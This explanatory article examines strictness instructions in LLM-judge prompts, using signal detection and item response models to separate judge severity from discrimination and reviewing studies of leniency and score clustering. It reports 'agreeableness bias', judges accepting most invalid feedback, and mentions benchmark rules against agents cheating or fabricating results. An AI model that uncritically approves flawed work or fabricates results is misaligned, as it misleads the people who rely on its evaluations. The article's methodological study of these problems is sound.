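# Strictness instructions for LLM judges and their effect on scores

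## What an LLM judge does and what makes it strict

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or classifies text, usually the output of another language model. Researchers and companies use such judges on work whose quality is a matter of degree, such as summaries, essays and chat replies, because human graders are slow and expensive. Many of them add a strictness instruction, which is wording in the judge's prompt meant to make it give lower scores or withhold the top one. This instruction may make the judge better at distinguishing good work from bad, or it may only lower the scores.

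### One judging call

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade 600 Korean essays and printed every prompt, so their set-up is a convenient example. The prompt begins with the model's role, an evaluator who scores essays directly and consistently. It then lists three criteria (content, organization and expression), each with a few questions, such as whether the evidence is sufficient and specific. A rubric defines each score on a scale of 1 to 5. A 5 is for work with almost no flaws, a 3 is for work that partly meets the criterion, and a 1 is for work that barely meets it or has severe flaws. The model receives the essay along with these instructions and returns a short block of structured text containing a whole-number score and a rationale (a written justification) for each criterion, plus an overall score.

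In this format, the judge writes the scores before the rationale. Unless it reasons before it starts to answer, the rationale cannot have influenced the scores, so there is reason for some caution in using the rationale as evidence of why a score fell.

A script then picks out the numbers and averages them over all the essays. The averages are comparable as long as one judge with one prompt grades everything. If the judges differ, a model graded by a lenient judge can outrank one graded by a strict judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes to remove this distortion by estimating each judge's strictness. Some judging calls are simpler. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave their judges a question, a candidate answer and the verified answer, and asked only for a verdict of correct or incorrect.

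In an invented example, an LLM judge scores an answer to the question of why the Moon has phases. The answer correctly explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes round the Earth. It then wrongly adds that at new moon the Earth lies between the Sun and the Moon, when in fact the Moon lies between the Sun and the Earth. A neutral judge, meaning the same model and rubric without any strictness instruction, gives the answer a 4 and writes that it is correct and clear, if brief. Adding a line to the prompt that says top scores should be rare lowers the score to 3.

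The score may have dropped from 4 to 3 for either of two reasons. The rationale may still read "correct and clear, if brief", but that verdict now gets a 3. Or the rationale may now include the error, which is that the answer has the new moon backwards. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened, so it would help to score a second answer that is identical except that it puts the Moon in the right place. If that answer also falls from 4 to 3, the judge has only become harsher. If it stays at 4 while the faulty answer drops, the judge has detected the error.

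Baseline prompts are not always neutral. Song and colleagues' baseline prompt for grading news summaries already describes the judge as strict, which they acknowledge. Their baseline prompt for essays includes a warning against high scores based only on an overall impression.

### Impressions and cut-points

Educational testing dealt with strict and lenient graders long before language models existed. *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) describes essay raters with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model how an observer decides whether a signal is present. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) uses DeCarlo's model to study raters whose habits change over time.

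In this model, a rater reads an essay and forms an impression of its quality, which is a point on a line from worse to better. Cut-points divide the line into scores. A four-point scale has three cut-points, drawn below as vertical bars. The x marks one answer that two judges perceive identically.

```
answer                            x
neutral   1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 4 4 4
strict    1 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 4
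          worse                        better
```

The neutral judge gives the answer a 4 and the strict judge gives it a 3. Severity is how low a judge scores relative to a stated reference, and it depends on how high the bar is for each score. The bars don't all have to move together. An instruction that top scores should be rare targets the bar for the top score, while a plain "be strict" presumably affects all of them.

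Impressions are also noisy: a poor essay sometimes leaves a better impression than a good one. Discrimination is the distance between the impressions that better and worse essays typically leave, relative to that noise. If the impressions overlap heavily, no placing of the bars will sort the essays well. (For a language model, "impression" is shorthand for whatever in its computation makes a high score more or less probable. The picture does not require an inner experience.)

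Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, applies a standard formula of this kind to LLM judges. The probability that judge $j$ gives item $i$ a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{j,k})$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, which nobody observes directly, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's discrimination, and $\beta_{j,k}$ sets the cut-point for score $k$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. To see what each part does, suppose a good answer has quality 1 and a middling answer has quality 0, and consider only the chance of a top score.

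| Judge | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ for top score | Good answer gets top score | Middling answer gets top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Stricter | 2 | 3 | 27% | 5% |
| More discriminating | 4 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The stricter judge gives both answers fewer top scores, but the good answer's odds of a top score are still about 7 times the middling answer's. The more discriminating judge gives the good answer more top scores and the middling answer fewer, which raises that ratio to about 55.

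In the middle row, the stricter judge's top scores are more reliable, even though it is no better at telling good answers from middling ones. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, 85% of its top scores go to good answers, compared with 73% of the neutral judge's. But nearly three quarters of the good answers now miss the top score, up from about a quarter under the neutral judge. An evaluator who checks only the answers with top scores would wrongly conclude that the instruction had made the judge better at recognizing good answers.

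Some researchers use a simpler formula. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model, in which the log-odds of the next score up against the current one are

$$\theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

that is, the item's quality minus the rater's severity, minus how hard it is to score well on the criterion, minus the difficulty of that particular step on the scale. One number, $\rho_r$, shifts all of a rater's cut-points equally. This is convenient, but as Park points out, the model assumes that every rater discriminates equally well. With it, a researcher can measure how much stricter an instruction made a judge, but has no parameter for whether the judge got better.

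In practice, judges that differ greatly in severity can be similar in discrimination. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. A judge's correlation with human scores is therefore a very poor guide to its severity. The judges were different models given the same prompt, so the study doesn't show how an instruction affects a single model. Sunkavalli also found that severity is not always a constant offset. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on weak essays.

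In Park's simulations of ten essay raters, making some raters stricter barely affected how accurately essays were sorted into their true categories. How well the raters could tell the categories apart (their discrimination) mattered more. But those simulations sorted the essays with a statistical model that first estimated each rater's cut-points, and a plain average of LLM scores has no such correction.

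### Two explanations for a lower score

Strictness instructions might lower average scores in two ways. They might move the cut-points, so that the judge assesses each answer as before but requires a better one for the same score. They might also make the judge examine answers more closely and find real flaws it would otherwise have missed. Both effects could occur at once, in proportions that differ by model and task.

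The distinction is easiest to put into numbers when the judge only accepts or rejects. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that a judge that rejects more may simply be more suspicious, and that a single accuracy figure cannot separate suspicion from better perception. Signal detection theory has a measure for each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

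$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(FA))$$

For a grader, $H$ is the share of flawed answers it rejects, and $FA$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, corresponds to discrimination, and the criterion, $c$, is the single cut-point. A grader with a more negative $c$ rejects answers more readily.

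Suppose a neutral judge rejects 80% of flawed answers and 20% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.7 and a criterion ($c$) of zero. Under a strictness instruction, it rejects 93% of the flawed answers but also 42% of the correct ones. Sensitivity is still about 1.7, and only the criterion has moved. The judge now makes fewer false passes (accepting flawed answers) but more false fails (rejecting correct ones). With equal numbers of flawed and correct answers, accuracy falls from 80% to about 75%.

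Language models can shift in this one-sided way. Dong and colleagues altered four models so that they became more likely to act in a test of whether a tool was worth using, and found no significant change in sensitivity. However, they retrained each model on a version of itself whose internal activations they had pushed in one direction, which is very different from adding a sentence to a grading prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a more comparable experiment, in which four judges classified items as safe or unsafe under a strict rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe, and ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones.

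This is consistent with moved cut-points, since borderline items lie nearest to them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that searched less thoroughly for problems under the lenient rubric would also call more items safe, so the direction of the changes can't distinguish between the two explanations. And for one of the judges, Claude Haiku, clear items changed almost as often as ambiguous ones (31.3% versus 34%).

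The threshold picture may be too simple. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. If the judge formed the same impression of an answer each time and the scale changed only the cut-points, the three sets of scores should agree almost perfectly after rescaling. Agreement was high for judgments such as whether two sentences mean the same, but dropped substantially for open-ended chat answers and summaries. Li and colleagues conclude that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a model applies the rubric. They used a sampling setting that lets scores vary from call to call, so part of the drop may be noise. Still, if changing the scale can alter a judge's impression of an answer, so can asking it to be strict, and the new impression is not necessarily better, since the judge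 might, for example, start to penalize brevity.

To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter needs to know which answers lost points and whether they deserved to. Comparing answers that contain planted errors with matched answers that don't can help show this. Chen and colleagues also checked the stated reasons. In 98% of the rejections of flawed recommendations, the judge named a requirement that the recommendation had in fact violated. A judge that had only become more suspicious would not often identify the right requirement.

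### Agreement with human graders

Most studies compare the judge's scores with human reference scores, often averaged over several graders, rather than using planted errors. Two common measures of agreement are Spearman correlation and root-mean-square error (RMSE). Spearman correlation measures how similarly the judge and humans rank the answers. It is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. RMSE measures how close the scores themselves are. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's and human scores, so 0 is a perfect match and large differences count heavily.

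The two can disagree about which judge is better. Say humans give three answers 3, 4 and 5. A judge that gives 2, 3 and 4 has a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 and an RMSE of 1. A judge that gives 4, 3 and 5 has the lower RMSE, 0.82, but has swapped two answers, and its Spearman correlation is only 0.5. Adding a point to every score would make the first judge perfect, and no such shift would repair the second. It follows that a strictness instruction can improve RMSE merely by pulling down a judge that was too generous. (Kappa and the intraclass correlation, two other common statistics, are also sensitive to such shifts.)

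People often call this sort of correction calibration, but the word has two meanings. In the first, a calibrated judge is as severe as a reference grader. Sunkavalli calibrated judges in this sense by using human-scored essays to estimate each judge's offset and then subtracting it. In the second, a calibrated judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A judge can have either property without the other. Below, calibration has only the first meaning.

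Rank agreement also has a weakness when scores bunch at the top. If 90 out of 100 answers receive a 5, the scores contain no information about the order of those 90, a loss known as the ceiling effect. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) discusses judges that have five scores available but effectively use only three. In the threshold picture, the ceiling effect occurs when the last cut-point lies below nearly all the judge's impressions. Raising the cut-point so that it falls among those impressions splits the 90 answers into two groups, and Spearman correlation can rise even though the judge perceives each answer exactly as before. A better ranking under a strict prompt therefore doesn't prove that the judge examined the answers more carefully, especially if the neutral judge gave nearly all of them full marks.

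## Why judges often give high marks by default

Evaluators usually add a strictness instruction because they expect the judge to be too generous. High marks alone don't show that a judge is generous, since the work may deserve them, so the evidence has to come from studies in which people graded the same answers.

### An early model of leniency

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried to measure leniency. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models marked each answer correct or incorrect against reference answers. People marked the same answers. In a check with three human graders, each agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so there was little doubt about which answers were right.

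Their model supposes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$. The rest of the time it ignores the answer and in effect tosses a weighted coin, which comes up "correct" with probability $P_+$. This gives the judge's chance of accepting a right answer and a wrong one:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = (1-P_c)P_+$$

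Subtracting the second from the first gives $P_c$, which can then be used to calculate $P_+$. For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates were $P_c = 0.87$ and $P_+ = 0.69$, which means it accepted about 96% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. For ten of the eleven judges, $P_+$ was between 0.69 and 0.99. Thakur and colleagues took values well above 0.5 as a sign that judges tend to accept answers when in doubt.

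However, a $P_+$ above one half means a judge's scores are too high only if it is also above the share $s$ of the model's answers that are right, because the judge accepts $sP_c + (1-P_c)P_+$ of the answers overall. The human graders accepted about 70% of all the answers, so GPT-4 Turbo, with a $P_+$ of 0.69, should give roughly the same scores as they did. It scored seven of the nine models slightly lower than the human graders. Llama-3 70B, with a $P_+$ of 0.90, scored all nine higher. JudgeLM's $P_+$ of 0.19 should have put its scores far below the human ones, but it scored eight of the nine models higher, so I would not rely on that estimate.

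The coin is also too simple because a judge's leniency can depend on the type of error. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete. Their example of an incomplete answer is a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" where the question needs Edward VI and Mary I. The human graders had instructions to reject such answers.

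### Judges that accept bad feedback

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Consensus* (unrelated to Song and colleagues' essay study). Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then classified every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models. About 7.5% were invalid because they made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code the student hadn't written.

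Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy barely reflects it because so few comments were invalid. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates, assuming 92.5% of comments are valid. The "typical" judge is set at the lower limits of both ranges, 96% and 75%.

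| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Verdicts correct | Comments judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Typical | 96% | 75% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 47% | 82% | 81% |

A judge that accepted every comment would have the best accuracy in the table but would find no bad feedback. The typical judge is not much better at finding it, yet it overestimates the share of valid comments by only about 2 points.

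Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid comments, more than any other judge, but it also rejected more valid ones than any other judge. It doesn't seem to have been better than the typical judge at telling them apart, since the signal detection formulas given earlier put the sensitivity ($d'$) of both at about 1.1. But Gemini was stricter, with a criterion ($c$) of about 0.4 compared with the typical judge's 1.2. Because there were so few invalid comments to catch, this made its estimate of overall quality worse. The largest error by any single judge in the study was also an underestimate. That judge put the share of valid comments from one model at 75.2%, when the human figure was 92.8%.

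Jain and colleagues propose two corrections that leave the judge's prompt unchanged. One is a minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. The veto kept 95.5% of valid comments and caught 30.9% of invalid ones, whereas a majority vote caught only 19.2%. The veto's largest error in estimating any model's share of valid comments was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The researchers calculated these figures after repairing many missing or misformatted verdicts. Without the repairs, the majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points, while the veto was much less affected.

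The other correction is a regression. If a share $g$ of a model's comments is valid, and a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid comments and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones, it will accept

$$g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

of the comments overall. The regression looks for values of $g$, $v^+$ and $v^-$ that best fit all 14 judges' verdicts on all 14 models, while staying close to the human labels where these exist. With human labels for five models, it estimated the sixth to within 1.2 points. With no labels it was off by up to 15.8, worse than simple voting. It also assumes that a judge's acceptance rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback.

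Both methods are better at correcting totals than at finding invalid comments. The regression adjusts a model's overall score without identifying the invalid comments. The veto still missed more than two thirds of them, and no voting rule could have caught them all, since at least 26% were accepted by all 14 judges.

### Leniency in newer models

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) found milder leniency in newer judges. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions about their dialect and culture, such as what Iraqis call the 25,000-dinar banknote, and graded 302 answers from three models. Each answer earned points for required content and lost points for errors, so a score could be negative. Five language models then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but none graded answers from its own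 company's models. The judges' prompt contained no strictness instruction.

Four of the five judges gave higher marks than the experts on average, by between 2.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-5.4, marked 1.1 points lower than the experts. Errors on individual answers were larger and went in both directions, so they partly cancelled out in the averages. Even GPT-5.4 was typically about 10 points away from the expert's mark on a given answer. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the other four on average, but its typical error was the largest of all five.

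The design probably makes judges look more lenient than they are. The experts wrote the penalty items after reading each answer and listed only errors they had found in it. On those items a judge can agree with the expert or miss the error, so it can be harsher than the expert only on the required content. An error the expert overlooked isn't in the rubric, so a judge gets no credit for spotting it.

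Whether a judge counts as lenient also depends on whose scores it is compared with. In the study by Abdoli and colleagues, one expert graded each answer, and they report that the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. A judge with a fixed standard could therefore be lenient compared with the Iraqi experts and harsh compared with the Egyptian ones.

### Judges that are stricter than people

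Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SecRespond* that their LLM judges were slightly stricter than a human expert. Their benchmark gives an AI agent a copy of a hacked computer's disk and asks it to work out what happened and how to repair the damage. Three language models graded the resulting reports on a list of narrow checkpoints, with up to 3 points for detecting a problem and up to 2 for the plan to fix it. A security expert who couldn't see the judges' scores graded 60 checkpoints, each for ten attempts by agents. The expert's and judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by 0.15 points on average. Wang and colleagues don't say how much stricter the judges were.

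The prompt told the judges to "be strict and objective" and to credit only what was explicitly in the report, so this isn't evidence about how judges behave by default. It also doesn't show that the instruction made them strict, because the study included no comparison with a neutral prompt. The checkpoints may have mattered more, since each point depended on a specific question, such as whether the report cited a file path or log line as evidence, which leaves judges little room to be generous.

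In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. Models whose answers received higher scores tended to give lower scores (correlation −0.685). Margalit and colleagues warn against concluding that better models are stricter because they see more flaws, since the study had only 12 models and the correlation doesn't show that strict judges are more accurate.

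The correlation also calls for caution because the method itself produces some negative correlation. It leaves out the scores that models gave themselves, so the best model never grades the best answers and the worst model never grades the worst. Suppose all 12 judges agreed on the score for each answer. The best model would still give the lowest average score, since its own good answers would be missing from the average, and the correlation would be exactly −1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the differences between judges would then be small, and the real differences were larger.

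These judges also had instructions in their prompt to use the full range of scores and avoid clustering at 7 and 8. If stronger models follow such instructions more closely, that could also make them look stricter, though nobody has tested this here.

### Why scores cluster

The warning about 7 and 8 is meant to stop judges from using only a few of the available scores. They do this partly because of how a language model produces a score. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and, with the usual settings for grading, writes the most probable one. Suppose the model gives 8 a probability of 45% and 7 a probability of 40% for one answer, and gives 8 a probability of 70% for a better answer. It writes 8 both times, so the scores don't show the difference (an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would). In the threshold picture, 8 covers a wide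 stretch of the line, while 7 and 9 cover narrow ones.

Judges also seem to give some numbers more often than others, regardless of the answer. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales, changing nothing else in the prompt. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 and compared them with those from a 0-to-5 scale. About 14% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points, and about 6% by more than 20. Scores changed more often on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, than on tasks with checkable answers.

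On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult open-ended requests, the average was 97.4 on the scale of 0 to 5. If the judge used whole numbers, at least 87% of the answers must have received a 5, a clear ceiling effect. The average fell to 93.3 on a scale of 0 to 10, and to 88.3 on an odd scale of 0.3 to 0.7. A change of numbers alone, with no request for strictness, thus took 9 points off the average. (GPT-5-mini had also written the answers, so its high marks may partly reflect a preference for its own work.)

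When the scale ran from 6 to 7, 16% of scores differed from the baseline by more than 10 points out of 100. When it ran from 6.2 to 7.2, which is just as wide, 81.5% did. The judge probably stops at the round number just below the top of the scale. If it gives a 7 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale to an answer that deserves full marks, the answer loses 20 points after conversion. On a scale of 1.3 to 2.04, an answer that got a 2 instead of full marks would lose only about 5 points, and only 12% of scores on that scale differed from the baseline by more than 10.

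Clustering and leniency are separate problems, although they often occur together. A judge that gave nearly everything a 3 out of 5 would cluster its scores without being lenient. If a strictness instruction moves the cluster from 8 to 6, the average falls but the scores are no more informative.

### Possible causes

Four explanations for high marks come up repeatedly: training rewards models for agreeable answers, judges miss flaws, rubrics describe the top score too vaguely, and the work really is good. The last has the best evidence. Human experts accepted about 92.5% of the programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' study. In *Agents-as-Peers*, one of the researchers graded 588 of the models' answers by hand and gave 90.3% of them at least 7 out of 10. These marks come from a single grader with a stake in the project, and Margalit and colleagues don't present them as anything more.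 Still, a judge that gave most of those answers at least 7 would mostly have been right, and its high average alone would not have been a reason to ask for strictness.

There is good evidence that judges let flaws through, but less evidence that they do so because they fail to see them. Overlooking a flaw can only raise a score, so a judge that misses flaws will seem lenient. The programming judges had to list the student's mistakes and analyse each comment before classifying it, yet many invalid comments still got past every judge. GPT-4 Turbo's success rates also differed greatly between wrong and incomplete trivia answers, which fits missed flaws better than general leniency. In Thakur and colleagues' study, some judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. The researchers suggest that those judges may have mistakenly graded one of the reference answers instead.

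But a judge can also detect a flaw and treat it as minor. GPT-4 Turbo may have detected that the Tudor list said "Edward" and accepted it as close enough. On the Arabic benchmark, the judges received a written description of every error they were supposed to penalize, yet four of them were still lenient on average. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether a judge missed a flaw or treated it as minor, but a researcher could ask the judge directly whether the flaw is present and how much it matters.

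Vague descriptions of the scores are a plausible cause of high marks, but there is little direct evidence for this. A judge that isn't given the difference between a 4 and a 5 may give a 5 to anything without an obvious fault. In the closest test, Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts, from a bare request for a verdict to detailed guidelines with examples. The longest prompt included a rule that incomplete answers are incorrect. Agreement with the human graders rose only slightly for the best judges and fell for the others, perhaps because weaker models couldn't follow so many instructions. The judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, so the results are weak evidence about a five-point scale on which "excellent" has no definition.

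Training is the most popular explanation and the least tested. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer to hear agreement, the models may learn to agree, and the habit may carry over to grading. Jain and colleagues call the pattern of accepting nearly everything "agreeableness bias", a term that suggests this explanation, but they didn't investigate the cause. A proper test would compare a model's grading on the same task before and after this kind of training. Thakur and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because all their language-model judges had already been trained to follow instructions.

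The prompt may also contribute. Jain and colleagues told their judges that a teaching assistant had written the feedback, which might lend it some authority, and their worked example gave the verdict "valid". The prompt did warn that comments might be invalid. Without a version that changed these details, we can't tell how much of the bias comes from the models and how much from the wording.

### When a strictness instruction can help

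A strictness instruction can make a judge's average score more accurate only if the judge is too lenient. If an instruction lowered every score on the Arabic benchmark by 5 points, the most lenient judge, Qwen Plus, would go from 6.6 points above the experts to 1.6 above, but GPT-5.4 would go from 1.1 points below them to 6.1 below. An evaluator therefore needs some human scores for the same task before deciding that a judge is too lenient, because a high average alone doesn't show that.

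Even when a judge is clearly lenient, telling it to be stricter may make it reject a lot of good work if the underlying problem is that it can't distinguish good work from bad very well. For example, the typical judge of programming feedback rejects 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones. Suppose an instruction moves only the judge's cut-point, so that it rejects 80% of invalid comments. With a sensitivity of 1.1, it would then also reject about 41% of valid ones. Because valid comments are much more common, about six of every seven comments it rejected would be valid.

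## What strictness instructions tell the judge to do

Some strictness instructions tell the judge to look for particular faults, and others only tell it to give lower scores. The six main instructions in published prompts are to take on a harsh role, assume the work has flaws, cap the score if evidence is missing, give a lower score when unsure, use the full range of scores, and keep top scores rare. Many strict prompts combine several of these.

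### Harsh roles and assumed flaws

The simplest strictness instruction tells the judge to be harsh. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had a language model grade four models' explanations for labelling texts as positive, neutral or negative. To make the judge stricter, he began its prompt with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." He also added a reminder to respond as a harsh critic and a final step in which the judge checks that it has been harsh but fair. He didn't specify any flaws to look for in these additions, so a judge could follow them just by lowering its scores. His original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so he was comparing a critical judge with a harsher one.

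The last step, in which the judge rereads its work to make sure it was harsh enough, is also somewhat one-sided, because the judge is more likely to correct a score that is too high than one that is too low. *MCP-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI agents use software tools, similarly requires a judge considering a score above 7 out of 10 to look again for any imperfection. This second look may reveal real flaws, but it isn't required for lower scores.

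Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave small language models the role of "a highly critical academic reviewer" and told them what to penalize, including vagueness, missing steps and incorrect terminology. Listing faults makes the instruction more specific, but it also changes what the judge is grading. The strict reviewer takes marks off a correct answer that is loosely worded, while the lenient version, "a supportive teacher", gives credit for the core idea. The strict role also fits badly with right-or-wrong tasks, where Laddha and colleagues told the judges to ignore the reasoning steps and return only "correct" or "incorrect". On those tasks, a missing step shouldn't count and there is no score to lower, which may be one reason the roles barely changed the best judges' accuracy.

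*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has a similar mismatch. It tells the judge to pick the best of several responses and to make its judgement "as strict as possible". If strictness lowers the judge's opinion of every response equally, the winner stays the same, so the instruction can only matter if it makes the judge notice different things.

Telling a judge to assume that flaws exist changes the burden of proof. Song and colleagues told their strict judge of news summaries, "Default assumption: the summary has flaws. Prove otherwise." They told their lenient judge to give at least 3 out of 5 unless the summary obviously failed. A summary with no clear strengths or faults would do badly with the strict judge and get a 3 from the lenient one. Many of these summaries probably did have flaws, since human graders gave them about 4.3 on average and the rubric reserves a 5 for work with no flaws.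 But the flaws in a typical summary were minor, which the instruction doesn't indicate.

A prompt for grading code in *UniACE* (2026) goes further and requires deductions "for every issue found". This may make the judge search more thoroughly, but it penalizes long work, which has more places for errors. *MCP-Bench* avoids this by grading the proportion of faults, so one error in 5 steps lowers the score as much as four errors in 20. Its judge must also "find flaws first, then acknowledge successes". Telling the judge what order to work in seems more likely than a harsh role to help it distinguish good work from bad, because it asks the judge to do something other than lower the score.

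### Missing evidence and doubt

A cap limits the score when something specific is missing. For essays, Song and colleagues wrote: "If there is no specific evidence, score that criterion 3 or below." *UniClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real-world tasks, sets several caps on a 0-to-1 scale. The limit is 0.40 if most of the required files are absent, 0.55 if there is no record of the agent's search and the agent could have guessed or made up the result, and 0.85 if only minor logs are missing. Scores near 1 are for work that is "both correct and auditable".

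A cap can widen the gap between two pieces of work, unlike a general request for harshness. If two submissions would each have scored 0.90 but one has no record of how the agent found the answer, the cap of 0.55 lowers only that one's score. But caps also erase differences among the submissions they affect. If two submissions worth 0.60 and 0.95 both lack the record, both get 0.55. A cap also depends on the judge correctly detecting what is missing.

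*WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, applies the same idea to each part of a task. Its judge assumes failure and gives credit only for what it has checked, and it must quote the file, image or log that supports the score. But the judge assumes the agent did not cheat unless it can quote evidence of cheating and is at least 85% confident. A cheating flag reduces the whole score to zero, so this rule protects the agent from the most damaging kind of mistake, even under a strict prompt.

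Rules about doubt tell the judge which way to lean when it is unsure. Laddha and colleagues' strict role ends with "If uncertain, lower the score", and *MCP-Bench* has nearly the same line. An early example is *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system from Sakana AI that writes research papers and reviews them. Its reviewer prompt includes the rule "If a paper is bad or you are unsure, give it bad scores". *TinyScientist* (2025), a toolkit for building research agents, includes a version of this prompt and an opposite version in which the reviewer accepts a paper if it is "good or you are unsure". The two prompts are otherwise almost identical, so comparing them would come close to isolating the effect of the rule about doubt.

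Thakur and colleagues' coin-toss model gives a rough idea of such a rule's effect. If GPT-4 Turbo had rejected the 13% of trivia answers on which it in effect guessed, it would have accepted none of the wrong answers instead of 9%, but only 87% of the right ones instead of 96%. Since about 70% of the answers were right, its accuracy would have fallen from about 94% to 91%. The share of answers it judged without guessing, $P_c$, would have stayed the same.

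This calculation assumes that a judge can tell when it is unsure. A rule about doubt has no effect on confident mistakes, which may be common. *The AI Scientist* tested its reviewer on 500 conference submissions. The version that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the version that used GPT-4o-mini accepted 1%, so the model mattered far more than any shared wording.

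### Range and rarity

Telling a judge to use the full range of scores isn't strict in itself, since it could raise some scores and lower others. But *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that judges using a 100-point scale almost never gave scores from 1 to 60 and strongly favoured numbers such as 90 and 95. Such a judge would mostly have to give lower scores to use more of the scale.

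In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a wider spread of scores helps a script choose between answers. The judge scores several answers to the same question, with the instruction to "use the full 0-100 range", and the script keeps the answer with the highest score. If several answers tie, the script keeps whichever the model wrote first, so a judge that gives them all 90 doesn't help it choose. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a prompt for grading written responses warns against "mid-range or 'safe' scores". This wording came from GEPA, a program that revises prompts automatically, so not every strict instruction reflects a person's decision to be strict.

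Song and colleagues told judges to use the full range of scores in their neutral prompts but not in their strict ones. Their comparison therefore tests the combined effect of adding several harsh rules and removing the instruction to spread scores.

A rarity instruction states how often high scores should occur. The prompt in *MCP-Bench* includes the lines "Most real-world executions should score 4–6. Scores of 8+ should be EXCEPTIONAL." It also tells the judge to start from 4 or 5 and go higher only with strong evidence.

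### Reasons for the instructions

Evaluators often publish a strict prompt without explaining it, so some of their reasons have to be inferred. Overton explains that he used one because he found the original judgments too "nice" to reveal subtle flaws or differences. On relevance, all four models averaged 5.00 out of 5, a complete ceiling effect.

Scores can also bunch together below the top of the scale. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared 32 models using three judges. The average scores of the best and worst base models (those without further training to follow instructions) were about 3.5 points apart. Among the "thinking" models, which reason before answering, the gap was about 1.5 points. The thinking models averaged roughly 5.5 to 7.5, presumably out of 10, so a rule about top scores would have affected few of their answers. The narrower gap may be accurate if the thinking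 models really are closer in quality.

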